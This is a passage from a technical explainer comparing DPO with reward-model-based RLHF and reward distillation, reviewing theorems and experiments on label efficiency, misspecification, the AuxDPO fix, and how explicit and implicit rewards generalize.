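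The reward models in the set also need to make different mistakes. Fisch and colleagues found no improvement from combining reward models saved at different points in one training run. For their experiment on summaries, they trained five models, each on a different subset of the relabeled pairs. The oracle had scored the longer response higher in 20% of the pairs in one subset, and in 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% in the others, so the models disagreed about length. This required knowing in advance that length was a likely source of error. Taking the worst case over the set would not guard against an error that all five models share, such as scoring confident but false statements too highly, because the models would agree.

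## How many human labels each method needs

Human preference labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer with a fixed number of them wants the method that learns more from each one. A simple argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training a reward model first cannot help. It relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. A reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons therefore contains no more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling new responses and scoring them with the model adds none either, because no person judges them. DPO learns from the comparisons directly, so it should do at least as well as a method that trains a reward model first.

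Swamy and colleagues also prove that under ideal conditions the two routes end at the same policy, however few comparisons there are. The explicit reward model and the policy's implicit reward must be able to represent exactly the same functions, and every stage of training must find the exact optimum. If there is a reference policy, the policy network must also be able to represent the best policy.

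The argument is right about how much information is available, but it depends on training using all of it. A few thousand comparisons are consistent with a vast number of reward functions, most of which predict new preferences badly. The one that training finds depends on how the model computes its reward, and a policy and a reward model built from the same network compute it differently. Discarding information can even help if most of it is noise.

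### A reward that depends on few features

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) first describe a case in which DPO and reward learning need equally many labels, and then construct one in which the reward model needs fewer. In the first case, each response has $d$ numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by the exponential of another weighted sum of the same features. The ideal policy then has the same weights as the reward, apart from the factor $\beta$, so DPO and reward learning estimate the same $d$ numbers from the same labels.

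A language model, however, writes one token at a time and has to choose the first token before the rest of the response exists. The ideal probability of a first token $a$ depends on the token's own reward, $r_1(a)$, and on what is likely to follow it:

$$\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{[r_1(a)+v(a)]/\beta},\qquad v(a)=\beta\log\sum_b\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b\mid a)\,e^{r_2(a,b)/\beta}$$

Here $r_2(a,b)$ is the reward for continuing with $b$ after $a$. The value function $v$ measures how good the continuations after $a$ tend to be. It depends on both the reward and the probability the reference policy gives each continuation.

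For example, suppose that an answer about why the sky is blue gets a reward of 1 if it mentions scattering and 0 otherwise, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The reference policy mentions scattering 60% of the time after the opening word "Sunlight", but only 5% of the time after "Well". Neither word is rewarded itself, but their values are 0.79 and 0.14, so the ideal policy multiplies the odds of "Sunlight" against "Well" by 3.7. If the reference policy mentioned scattering equally often after both words, this factor would be 1, even with the same reward. A reward model only has to detect whether an answer mentions scattering, whereas DPO has to infer from the labels the right adjustment to the policy for every opening word.

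Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about responses of two tokens. Each first token has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect its reward. The researchers choose the features of the second token so that the value function depends on all $d$ features of the first. The correct weights for the first token are then

$$\theta_{\text{reward}}=w_{\text{sparse}},\qquad \theta_{\text{policy}}=w_{\text{sparse}}+w_{\text{dense}}$$

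where $w_{\text{sparse}}$ has $k$ nonzero entries and $w_{\text{dense}}$ can have $d$.

In the theorem, error is the average squared difference between the learned and the true reward differences on the training pairs. With $n$ comparisons, the error of a reward model restricted to $k$ features is at most of order $k\log d/n$. DPO's error is of order $d/n$, and in the worst case no other way of estimating the policy's weights from the labels improves on that order. Each weight estimated from noisy labels adds about $1/n$ to the error. The reward model has only $k$ such weights, and the factor $\log d$ arises because it isn't known in advance which ones they are.

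Suppose that 50 of 1,000 features matter, so $k$ is 50 and $d$ is 1,000. That 5% share is in line with a measurement cited by Shi and colleagues, in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its network's features. Ignoring constants, $k\log d$ is 345, so DPO needs about 2.9 times as many comparisons as a reward model for the same error. The reward model's advantage shrinks as more features matter and disappears when about 145 do.

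### Limits of the theorem

The lower bound for DPO holds only if $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, which is a million comparisons in this example. Achieving the smaller error for the reward model also requires finding the best set of 50 features among about $10^{85}$ possible sets. A practical alternative penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero, but its guarantee is weaker. The table gives the errors for a million comparisons, again ignoring constants.

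| Estimate | Order of the error | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best set of 50 features | $k\log d/n$ | 0.0003 |
| Reward model, penalty on the weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.019 |
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.001 |

With the practical estimator, the guarantee for the reward model is worse than the one for DPO unless there are fewer than about 2,900 comparisons, and the lower bound for DPO does not apply to samples that small. Developers rarely impose sparsity of either kind when they train reward models, and without it the guarantee for a linear reward model is of order $d/n$, the same as DPO's. Any practical advantage of reward models must therefore come from a tendency of neural networks to find simple functions on their own.

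The task is also artificial in other ways. Shi and colleagues give both models the correct weights for the second token, every response in the data repeats its first token as its second, and the proof does not extend to three tokens. The lower bound treats $w_{\text{dense}}$ as unknown, although in principle one could calculate it from the reference policy without any labels.

The separation is narrower for the final policies. Two-stage RLHF falls short of the ideal policy by at most the order of $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$, while DPO falls short by at least the order of $d^2/n$ for the least favorable vocabulary. With the same numbers, $d^2/n$ is the larger quantity only up to about 2.9 million comparisons, and the lower bound applies only from a million. The theorem proves that DPO can need more labels and identifies a cause, but it gives a poor estimate of how many more.

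Shi and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real network. They trained GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for the better and the safer of two answers. One copy learned an explicit reward, and another learned an implicit reward through DPO. With both kinds of label, the explicit reward did better than the implicit one as the number of pairs fell.

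This experiment compared the learned rewards, not the responses the trained policies write. The two copies also used the same training settings, which may have put DPO at a disadvantage. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO worked much better with a low learning rate, and they set it ten times lower for DPO than for their reward models.

### Whether judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose, more generally, that a reward model could learn more from the same labels because judging a response is simpler than producing one in many tasks. In their example of a maze, judging a path only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every point to produce one.

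If networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model needs fewer comparisons to become accurate than a policy trained directly on them. The second stage of RLHF then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than the policies DPO can reach. With unlimited labels, RLHF should lose this advantage because the data would fully determine the best policy.

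The researchers tested the idea on summaries of Reddit posts, with Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters and about 93,000 human comparisons. They trained an explicit reward model on the same comparisons as DPO, starting from the same network. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the starting policy, kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and ran DPO on these new pairs. They call this online DPO, although they sampled all the summaries before training began.

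With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy trained on the new pairs had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than ordinary DPO's. The reward model also improved a policy that DPO had already trained on the same human comparisons. The improved policy did better than one trained twice on the human-labeled pairs, so additional training steps do not explain the gain.

The explicit reward model also predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implicit reward. Removing the reference policy from the implicit reward closed only part of this gap. When the researchers used the rewards to pick the best of several summaries, the more accurate reward led to better picks as the number of candidates grew.

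Some of the advantage may come from the new summaries, regardless of their labels. In one variation, the starting policy wrote all the summaries and GPT-4o labeled them. The researchers trained DPO and a reward model on these labels, then had the reward model rank more summaries from the starting policy. Training on those rankings only matched ordinary DPO. The reward model did help when it ranked summaries from the policy that DPO had trained.

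To test their explanation further, Swamy and colleagues looked for tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the model summarized each post in two words, which takes almost no planning, and the additional round with a reward model raised the win rate by about 1 point at most. In another, the labels came from ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A judge has to know the human summary to apply this measure, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The additional round did not help, although there was still room for improvement, since a second pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly.

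Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as ones the same size as the policy, and larger ones were not noticeably better. This is further evidence that judging summaries is fairly easy.

The evidence on the number of labels is weaker. When the researchers cut the human comparisons to smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, the gap between the two methods stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They note that fewer comparisons may lead to a simpler reward model, so the gap need not grow. But a growing gap would also have fit the hypothesis, so a steady one does little to confirm it. All these experiments except the two with modified tasks also involve the same kind of short summary.

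### A judge that cannot write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit rewards are often less accurate than explicit ones, but dispute that this is because the policy has to learn to generate good responses. They prove that a policy's implicit reward can be accurate for every response even when the policy almost never produces a correct one.

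This is because an implicit reward measures a change in probability. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts and $\beta$ is 0.5. To give every correct answer an implicit reward 1 point higher than every incorrect answer, training has to multiply the probability of correct answers by at most $e^2$, or 7.4. The resulting policy's implicit reward separates correct from incorrect answers perfectly, but the policy still solves the problem less than once in 100 million attempts. It is also the optimal policy for a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones, so two-stage RLHF with the same $\beta$ would lead to the same policy.

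Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph (a network of points) that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. They generated 1,000 training graphs and 200 test graphs with 10 points each. For each graph, the preferred response was a valid cycle and the other was an invalid ordering of the points. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on the training pairs, starting from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters.

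On the test graphs, the implicit reward scored the valid cycle higher 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward did so 98.0% of the time. When the researchers sampled one answer per graph from the policy behind the implicit reward, none of the answers was a valid cycle, on either the training or the test graphs.

This is strong evidence that a policy can learn to judge answers without learning to write them, and it undercuts the claim that implicit rewards are less accurate because writing is harder. It is weaker evidence about how many labels each method needs, because both models had the same 1,000 pairs and came close to perfect accuracy, so a difference would hardly have shown. The experiment also doesn't contradict the theorem of Shi and colleagues, because that theorem concerns how precisely a given number of labels determines the policy's weights. A policy that never finds a valid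 cycle is still useless for the task, however well its implicit reward ranks answers it didn't write.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to how each model generalizes from a label. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a label in favor of one answer tends to raise the scores of its paraphrases too. DPO's implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens, relative to the reference policy. Raising it for one wording can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. If so, DPO learns about fewer responses from each label and needs more labels to cover the same range of wordings.

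They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward models were consistently more accurate on held-out pairs from the same dataset. This explanation also fits the ROUGE-L result, because ROUGE-L counts exact words and gives no credit for recognizing a paraphrase. That experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

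### What carries over to regression

The theorems by Shi and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues are about two-stage RLHF, which learns a reward model and then finds the best policy for it. Reward distillation has the same first stage, so results about how many labels an accurate reward model needs also apply to reward distillation. Its second stage is a regression instead, so the policy benefits from an accurate reward model only if the regression reproduces the model's scores.

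In the two-token task, a policy distilled from the reward model can match the reward model's error on the original training pairs. The policy still has 1,000 weights to learn, including those that represent the value function, but it learns them from scores instead of labels. A frozen reward model always gives the same pair the same score gap, and the policy margin in this task is a linear function of the weights, so 1,000 scored pairs with independent features determine all 1,000 weights exactly. The original training pairs are enough for this. The policy's error on them is then of order $k\log d/n$ if the reward model found the right features. DPO needs more comparisons because it has to average out annotators' disagreements separately for every weight.

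A real policy has billions of weights, and a finite set of scored pairs leaves much of its behavior undetermined, as the example with an unscored third answer showed. Online training, which samples responses from the current policy, reduces this problem. Shi and colleagues trained this way in their experiments on models that cannot represent the truth, but they replaced PPO with a regression of policy margins on score gaps because it was more stable. Their version of RLHF was therefore online reward distillation. Their test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs did not include distillation, so it does not show whether a distilled policy keeps the reward model's advantage.

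In their summarization experiments, Swamy and colleagues sampled the responses before training, as in offline distillation, but they used the reward model only to choose the best and worst summary for each post. Their results support using human labels to train a reward model and then applying it to new responses. The results do not show that regression on the score gaps would do better than DPO on the same machine-labeled pairs.

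### Counting labels fairly

Distillation can use unlimited unlabeled pairs, which help the policy reproduce the oracle's judgments more closely but do not make the oracle more accurate. Once the policy follows the oracle well, it learns little from further scored pairs.

Swamy and colleagues saw something like this limit when they tested whether redundant examples make training easier, as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku puzzle easier even when the clues already determine the solution. They took prompts from a second dataset and had the reward model rank new summaries for them, which nearly tripled the training data without any new human labels. The policy's win rate barely changed. They trained on rankings, so a similar increase might help more with score gaps, but the test gives no reason to expect a large gain.

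A reward model used as an oracle also had to be trained on labels. If a developer compares DPO on 10,000 human comparisons with distillation from a public reward model trained on 500,000, distillation benefits from 50 times as many labels. The result may matter to a developer who can download the reward model for free, but it does not show that distillation uses labels more efficiently. To test that, the developer would have to train the reward model on the same 10,000 comparisons.

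| Training | Human comparisons behind the policy | Machine-scored pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on human labels | $n$ | None |
| Distillation from a reward model trained on the same labels | $n$ | Any number |
| Distillation from a public reward model | All those used to train that model | Any number |
| DPO on a public reward model's labels | All those used to train that model | Any number |
| Distillation from a test suite or answer checker | None, but someone has to write the tests or answers | Any number |

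The fourth row matters because DPO can also use pairs that people haven't labeled if a reward model marks the better response, as in the experiments of Matrenok and colleagues. These experiments compare preference labels with reward scores fairly, but they cannot show how many human comparisons either method needs, because both methods rely on the same human comparisons.

The direct comparison by Fisch and colleagues ended in a tie, but it is closer to a test of offline distillation against DPO on human labels. A reward model may well learn more from each label, but that did not produce a better policy in this test.

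## When the policy or the reward model cannot represent the truth

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters represents the function it has to learn. More labels reduce the errors that come from a small sample, but errors from misspecification remain even with unlimited labels. A reward model is misspecified if it cannot reproduce the differences in true reward, and a policy is misspecified if it cannot reproduce the ideal policy. Both happen in practice. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion, and developers often save memory by freezing most of a policy's layers.

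### Four cases with unlimited preferences

Shi and colleagues compare DPO with two-stage RLHF when both are trained on unlimited preference data for pairs from the reference policy and every stage of training finds the exact optimum. They judge the resulting policies by the KL-regularized objective with the true reward.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
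| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | Equal, and both reach the ideal policy | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage RLHF is at least as good | Either can be better |

The top right and bottom left cells follow almost directly from the definitions. If only the policy is too weak, two-stage RLHF learns the true reward and then picks the best policy available, which no other method can beat. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO finds the ideal policy because it doesn't use a separate reward model. Shi and colleagues give small examples that show the methods can differ in both cases.

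One of them has three possible responses. Picture them as a long, a short and a medium-length answer, which the reference policy gives equally often. Training can change only one number, $\theta$, which controls length:

$$\pi_\theta(\text{long})\propto e^{\theta},\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{short})\propto e^{-\theta},\qquad \pi_\theta(\text{medium})\propto 1$$

Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are then $a$, $-a$ and 0, where $a=\beta\theta$. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the long answer, 1 for the short one and 0 for the medium one. Raising $\theta$ makes the policy fit the preference for long over medium better and the preference for short over medium worse. The two effects balance at zero, so DPO leaves the policy at the reference, where the objective is 0.67. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a policy that nearly always gives the long answer reaches 0.89 after the KL penalty, and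 two-stage RLHF finds it or its mirror image. (An actual training run would need some random noise to get started, because the gradient of the objective at the reference policy is also zero.)

If the same restriction applies to the reward model instead, and the policy can take any form, the reward model learns to score all three answers equally. The objective for two-stage RLHF therefore stays at 0.67. Offline distillation from this reward model would stay there too, since every score gap is zero. DPO reaches the ideal policy, which splits almost all its probability between the long and the short answer and has an objective of 0.96.

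DPO with a weak policy can still fail when it samples new responses. In a version with rewards of 12, 12 and 0, Shi and colleagues prove that DPO stays at the reference policy even with PILAF, a sampling scheme designed to make online DPO follow the RLHF objective. A preference probability cannot exceed 1, so DPO barely distinguishes a reward difference of 12 from one of 6, while the RLHF objective includes the full difference.

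When both models are too weak, the comparison depends largely on how they are weak. If the explicit and implicit rewards can represent exactly the same functions, the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved still holds, but online DPO can beat both offline DPO and two-stage RLHF. In one example, the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, $\beta$ is 1 and $\theta$ must stay between −2 and 2. Offline DPO and two-stage RLHF give the best answer 59% of the time, and online DPO does so 87% of the time. As the online policy comes to favor the long answer, it samples fewer pairs of short and medium answers, and those pairs had kept $\theta$ from moving further.

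If one class of rewards is larger than the other, either method can do better. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a more flexible reward model hurts. The model overstates the reward differences by a factor of two, so two-stage RLHF moves too far from the reference policy. But the loss in the objective is less than 0.00001, so the example proves only that the ranking of the two methods can reverse.

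Shi and colleagues expect the policy to be weaker than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to learn the value function described in the previous section as well as the reward. This would favor two-stage RLHF in practice, but the four cases do not establish how large the advantage is.

### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested each case with GPT-2 Large, using an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They made the policy weak by freezing the first half of its layers. The strong reward model was the true reward itself. For the weak one, they trained only the last layer block and the output head of a GPT-2 model on about 9,000 safety comparisons. For both methods, they trained on responses sampled from the current policy and repeated every run with three random seeds.

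| Policy | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | RLHF gains a clear advantage as the rewards are scaled up |
| Weak | Strong | RLHF is better |
| Strong | Weak | DPO is better |
| Weak | Weak | DPO is better |

The first row is consistent with the theory, which predicts that the two methods reach the same final policy by different paths. Online DPO approximates the RLHF objective well only while the errors in its implicit rewards are small, and larger rewards make larger errors possible. The researchers tried reward scales of 0.4, 1 and 4.

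The "RLHF" in these tests was online reward distillation, and the DPO was online too. The second row is therefore evidence that distillation can work better with a weak policy if its scores are right and its responses are fresh.

The last two rows are harder to interpret because DPO had better and more plentiful feedback. It received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for every new pair, while distillation depended on a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset. The weak reward model's limited capacity may therefore explain only part of why it did worse than DPO.

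The researchers also cite larger studies in support. In one, a movie review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO beat PPO, which the researchers attribute to a weak reward model. But DPO also beat PPO when PPO trained on the true scores, so a weak reward model cannot be the whole explanation.

### DPO as a weighted projection

In the examples so far, DPO with a weak policy stays at the reference or falls short of the best available policy. It can also make the policy worse than it was before training. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show this in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* by asking which implicit reward DPO chooses when none of the available ones is right.

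Let $\mathcal R$ be the set of implicit rewards that the policy can express, and let $n_{y,y'}$ be the number of times the data compare responses $y$ and $y'$. With enough labels, DPO finds

$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{\hat r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{y,y'}n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{y,y'}\,\|\,\hat p_{y,y'}\big)$$

where $p^*_{y,y'}$ is the true probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\hat p_{y,y'}$ is the probability that the implicit reward predicts. The proof takes one line, because the average logistic loss on a pair equals this KL divergence plus a constant that does not depend on the policy.

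Geometrically, DPO projects the true reward onto the set $\mathcal R$. If the true reward is in the set, the error on every pair can be zero at once, and how often each pair occurs does not matter as long as the data compare enough pairs. Otherwise, reducing the error on one pair increases it on another, and DPO gives more weight to the pairs that occur more often. The result then depends on how the data were collected.

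NVIDIA's RPO minimizes the same divergence between preference probabilities as DPO, but computes the target probabilities from score gaps. If the scores come from a perfect oracle and are not rescaled, RPO makes the same projection as DPO with unlimited labels, so replacing labels with exact scores does not remove the problem.

### A reversed preference

Gopalan and colleagues show the problem with the same one-parameter policy but different rewards: 1 for the long answer, 2 for the short one and 0 for the medium one. The reference policy gives all three equally often, so its average reward is 1. Annotators prefer short to long 73% of the time, long to medium 73% and short to medium 88%.

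The policy should clearly favor the short answer, which requires a negative $a$. Suppose the data contain 50 comparisons of long with medium and only 5 of each of the other pairs. Fitting the 50 comparisons requires a margin of 1 in favor of the long answer, which the policy can produce only by raising $a$. Raising $a$ also makes the short answer less likely.

DPO settles at $a=0.40$. The long answer's probability rises from 0.33 to 0.47, while the short answer, which is the best, becomes the least likely as its probability falls to 0.21. The average reward falls to 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO instead settles at $a=-0.43$, the short answer gets a probability of 0.48, and the average reward rises to 1.17.

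Unlike the overfitting described earlier, this failure occurs even with the exact preference probabilities, so no label is misleading by chance. The minimization is also exact, and the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so poor coverage is not the cause. IPO fails in the same way on the unbalanced data, though it moves less far, to 0.10.

### AuxDPO

The repair that Gopalan and colleagues propose starts from what two-stage RLHF would do with a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference. In that case the reward affects the solution only through

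$$\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

averaged over prompts. The gradient here is taken with respect to the policy's parameters, so the sum measures how strongly the reward pushes on each parameter. Two rewards with the same sum lead to the same policy. AuxDPO therefore adds a correction $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response, chosen so that the corrections contribute nothing to this sum:

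$$m=\big[\hat r_\theta(y_w)+\delta(y_w)\big]-\big[\hat r_\theta(y_l)+\delta(y_l)\big],\qquad \mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]=0$$

Training minimizes the DPO loss over the policy and the corrections together. In the example, the constraint requires equal corrections for the long and the short answer, because changes in $\theta$ push those two in opposite directions. The true rewards then split into a part that the policy can express and a part that it can ignore:

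$$(1,\,2,\,0)=(-0.5,\,0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$$

With these corrections, all three pairs fit exactly, so their counts no longer affect the result. AuxDPO settles at $a=-0.5$ for both datasets, which raises the average reward to 1.20.

The policy can still do better than this. The published figures correspond to a $\beta$ of 1, and for that value the objective peaks at about $a=-1.0$, where the average reward is 1.42. AuxDPO stops halfway because its derivation assumes that the policy hardly changes.

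For a real model, AuxDPO stores two extra numbers, called corrections, per preference pair. An 8-billion-parameter network has far more parameters than a dataset has responses, so the gradients of different responses will usually be linearly independent. When they are, only corrections of zero satisfy the constraint exactly on the training data, and AuxDPO reduces to DPO. The version for large models therefore penalizes violations within each small batch instead, and adds a term that keeps the corrections from shrinking to zero. The theoretical guarantee does not directly cover this version.

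It nevertheless did well in tests. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and then graded the answers it generated for held-out questions. They also trained it on UltraFeedback and gave it the same kind of test. The starting model answered 25.4% correctly.

| Training data | DPO | IPO | AuxDPO |
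|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 46.6% | 47.2% | 52.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 27.1% | 31.7% | 39.3% |

AuxDPO also ranked held-out pairs more accurately than DPO for all three models tested. The largest differences came from training on UltraFeedback and testing on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preference judgments. In that test, DPO lowered the accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

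AuxDPO was also clearly ahead when the researchers trained only the last layer block or a small set of added weights, as one would expect if it corrects for a weak policy. But the extra numbers may help in other ways, such as by absorbing labels that the policy would otherwise memorize. The tests do not compare AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF or reward distillation, so they do not show whether it closes the gap that motivated it. It also used far more memory, about 82 gigabytes on most of the GPUs versus 29 for DPO.

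### Distillation on the same example

Neither Gopalan nor Shi tried offline reward distillation on the three-answer example, but the calculation is short. Assume a perfect oracle that scores the answers 1, 2 and 0. The comparison of long with medium has weight $w$, and the other two have weight 1. The distillation loss is then

$$(-1-2a)^2+w\,(1-a)^2+(2+a)^2$$

The three terms are for long against short, long against medium, and short against medium. Setting the derivative to zero gives

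$$a=\frac{w-4}{w+5}$$

With equal weights, $a$ is −0.5, the same as for AuxDPO. At a weight of 4 the policy does not change, and at any larger weight distillation reverses the preference, even though every score is correct. The next table compares distillation with DPO given unlimited labels, with $\beta$ at 1. Average true rewards are in parentheses.

| Pairs | DPO | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
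| Equal weights | −0.43 (1.17) | −0.50 (1.20) |
| Long against medium has weight 4 | 0.04 (0.99) | 0.00 (1.00) |
| Long against medium has weight 10 | 0.40 (0.90) | 0.40 (0.90) |
| Long against medium has weight 100 | 0.91 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.85) |
| Sampled from the current policy | −0.87 (1.36) | −1.00 (1.42) |

The choice of pairs matters far more here than the choice of loss. Offline distillation lacks the advantage that two-stage RLHF has with a weak policy, because it fits score gaps on the given pairs, while RLHF maximizes average reward. The two objectives coincide under the premises of Theorem 1, but a weak policy violates one of those premises.

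The last row shows how to recover the advantage. Distillation on fresh samples is equivalent to online reinforcement learning, as noted earlier, and Shi and colleagues give the relation for pairs drawn independently from the current policy:

$$\nabla J(\pi_\theta)=-\frac{1}{4\beta}\,\nabla\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(y)-r(y')-m_\theta(y,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The gradient on the right treats the sampled responses as fixed. Distillation on such pairs stops only where the RLHF objective also has zero gradient, which in this example is at the best available policy. Pairs from the reference policy give nearly the same result when $\beta$ is large, because the current policy then stays close to the reference. When $\beta$ is 1, they give the right direction but only half the distance. The first row of the table shows this case, because a reference policy that gives all three answers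 equally often also samples all three pairs equally often.

Equal weights therefore do not help in every case. Suppose the reference policy gives the long answer 87% of the time, the medium one 12% and the short one 2%, for an average reward of 0.90. Distillation with equal weights shifts the policy toward shorter answers, but most of the shifted probability goes to the medium answer, and the average reward falls to 0.86. If the pairs come from the reference policy instead, most compare long with medium, so the policy moves toward the long answer and the average reward rises to 0.93. A weight on the long-medium pair that would have been harmful with the earlier reference policy is appropriate with this one.

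Selecting pairs by score also changes the weights. Several experiments described earlier kept only the best and worst of a group of sampled responses. In the example with equal starting probabilities, this selection would leave only pairs of short and medium answers, and both methods would settle at $a=-2$. The average reward would rise to 1.75, but the policy would move further from the reference than is optimal under the objective.

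DPO can also use fresh pairs if an oracle labels them. If those labels reflect the true preference probabilities, DPO gains almost as much as distillation does in this example.

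## Responses and prompts unlike the training data

A policy has to answer prompts that were not in its training data, and its responses seldom match the training responses word for word. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether DPO generalizes as well as methods that learn an explicit reward. Their first results suggested that it did about as well as PPO, but they thought the question needed a more thorough study. The results of later experiments varied with how the test conditions differed from the training data.

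The question about the blue sky illustrates four of them. A response may give the same explanation in other words or in French. The subject may change, say to algebra. The sample of preferences may be biased even though every label is correct, for example if the shorter answer was better in most pairs. And the policy may produce responses that the data never covered, such as the nonsensical answer C.

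### New wording and new subjects

Razin and colleagues also compared explicit and implicit reward models, which they trained from six chat models, on new wording and new subjects. One group of reward models learned from 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. To change only the wording, the researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish. To change the subject, they used mathematics and programming pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. A second group learned from 1,000 RewardMATH pairs instead.

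The table shows the percentage of the time each type ranked the better response higher. The figures are averages over the six models, with three training runs each. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test pairs | Explicit, chat training | Implicit, chat training | Explicit, mathematics training | Implicit, mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
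| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, programming | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After chat training, the explicit models were more accurate on every version of the chat responses, but most of this lead was already present with the original wording. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit models' by 6.7. Translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' by about 3. Razin and colleagues regard the lead on ordinary test pairs as the same effect, since those pairs also express familiar kinds of content in new words.

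The implicit models handled changes of subject better than the explicit models. They did much better on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the explicit models did little better than guessing, and they also led on programming. The two types tied on RewardMATH. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards do better when the subject changes.

The explicit and implicit models differed most after training on mathematics. Both were about 97% accurate on held-out RewardMATH pairs, but on RewardBench's mathematics pairs the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The researchers count this as a change of wording because both datasets consist of mathematics problems, but the datasets may differ in other ways. Oddly, the implicit models did much better on RewardBench's mathematics pairs after training on chat than after training on mathematics.

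Each test contained only 200 pairs, so a difference of two or three points could come from the choice of pairs. Both types also trained with the same learning rate, which might have disadvantaged one of them. But the pattern held when the researchers varied the learning rate and $\beta$ for the largest model.

### Why implicit rewards depend on exact words

Razin and colleagues base their explanation for the effect of wording, outlined earlier, on an analysis of a single training step. They hold the network's internal representations fixed and train only its last layer. Let $h(y)$ be the representation of a whole response. After a step on a pair with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the explicit score of any other response $y$ changes in proportion to

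$$\big\langle h(y),\ h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big\rangle$$

This inner product is positive if the representation of $y$ is more closely aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected response. If "certainly" has nearly the same representation as "yes", training on a label that marks "yes" as preferred to "no" also raises the score of "certainly".

Implicit rewards behave differently because the last layer of a language model has separate weights for every word. Suppose a policy answers a question with "yes" 40% of the time, "certainly" 30%, "no" 20% and "never" 10%. A DPO step on the same label, which prefers "yes" to "no", adjusts only the weights for those two words. The probabilities must sum to 1, so a small step might lower "certainly" from 30% to 29.3% and "never" from 10% to 9.8%. Both fall by the same factor, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training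 continues. DPO therefore doesn't teach the policy to favor "certainly" over "never", and it makes "certainly" less likely even though that word means the same as "yes".

Razin and colleagues prove, for responses of one token, that the implicit reward is exactly 50% accurate on pairs of responses that never appeared in training. They also prove that, with enough training, the explicit reward correctly ranks at least every pair that the widest-margin linear rule for the training pairs does. The number of such pairs depends on how well the representations capture meaning.

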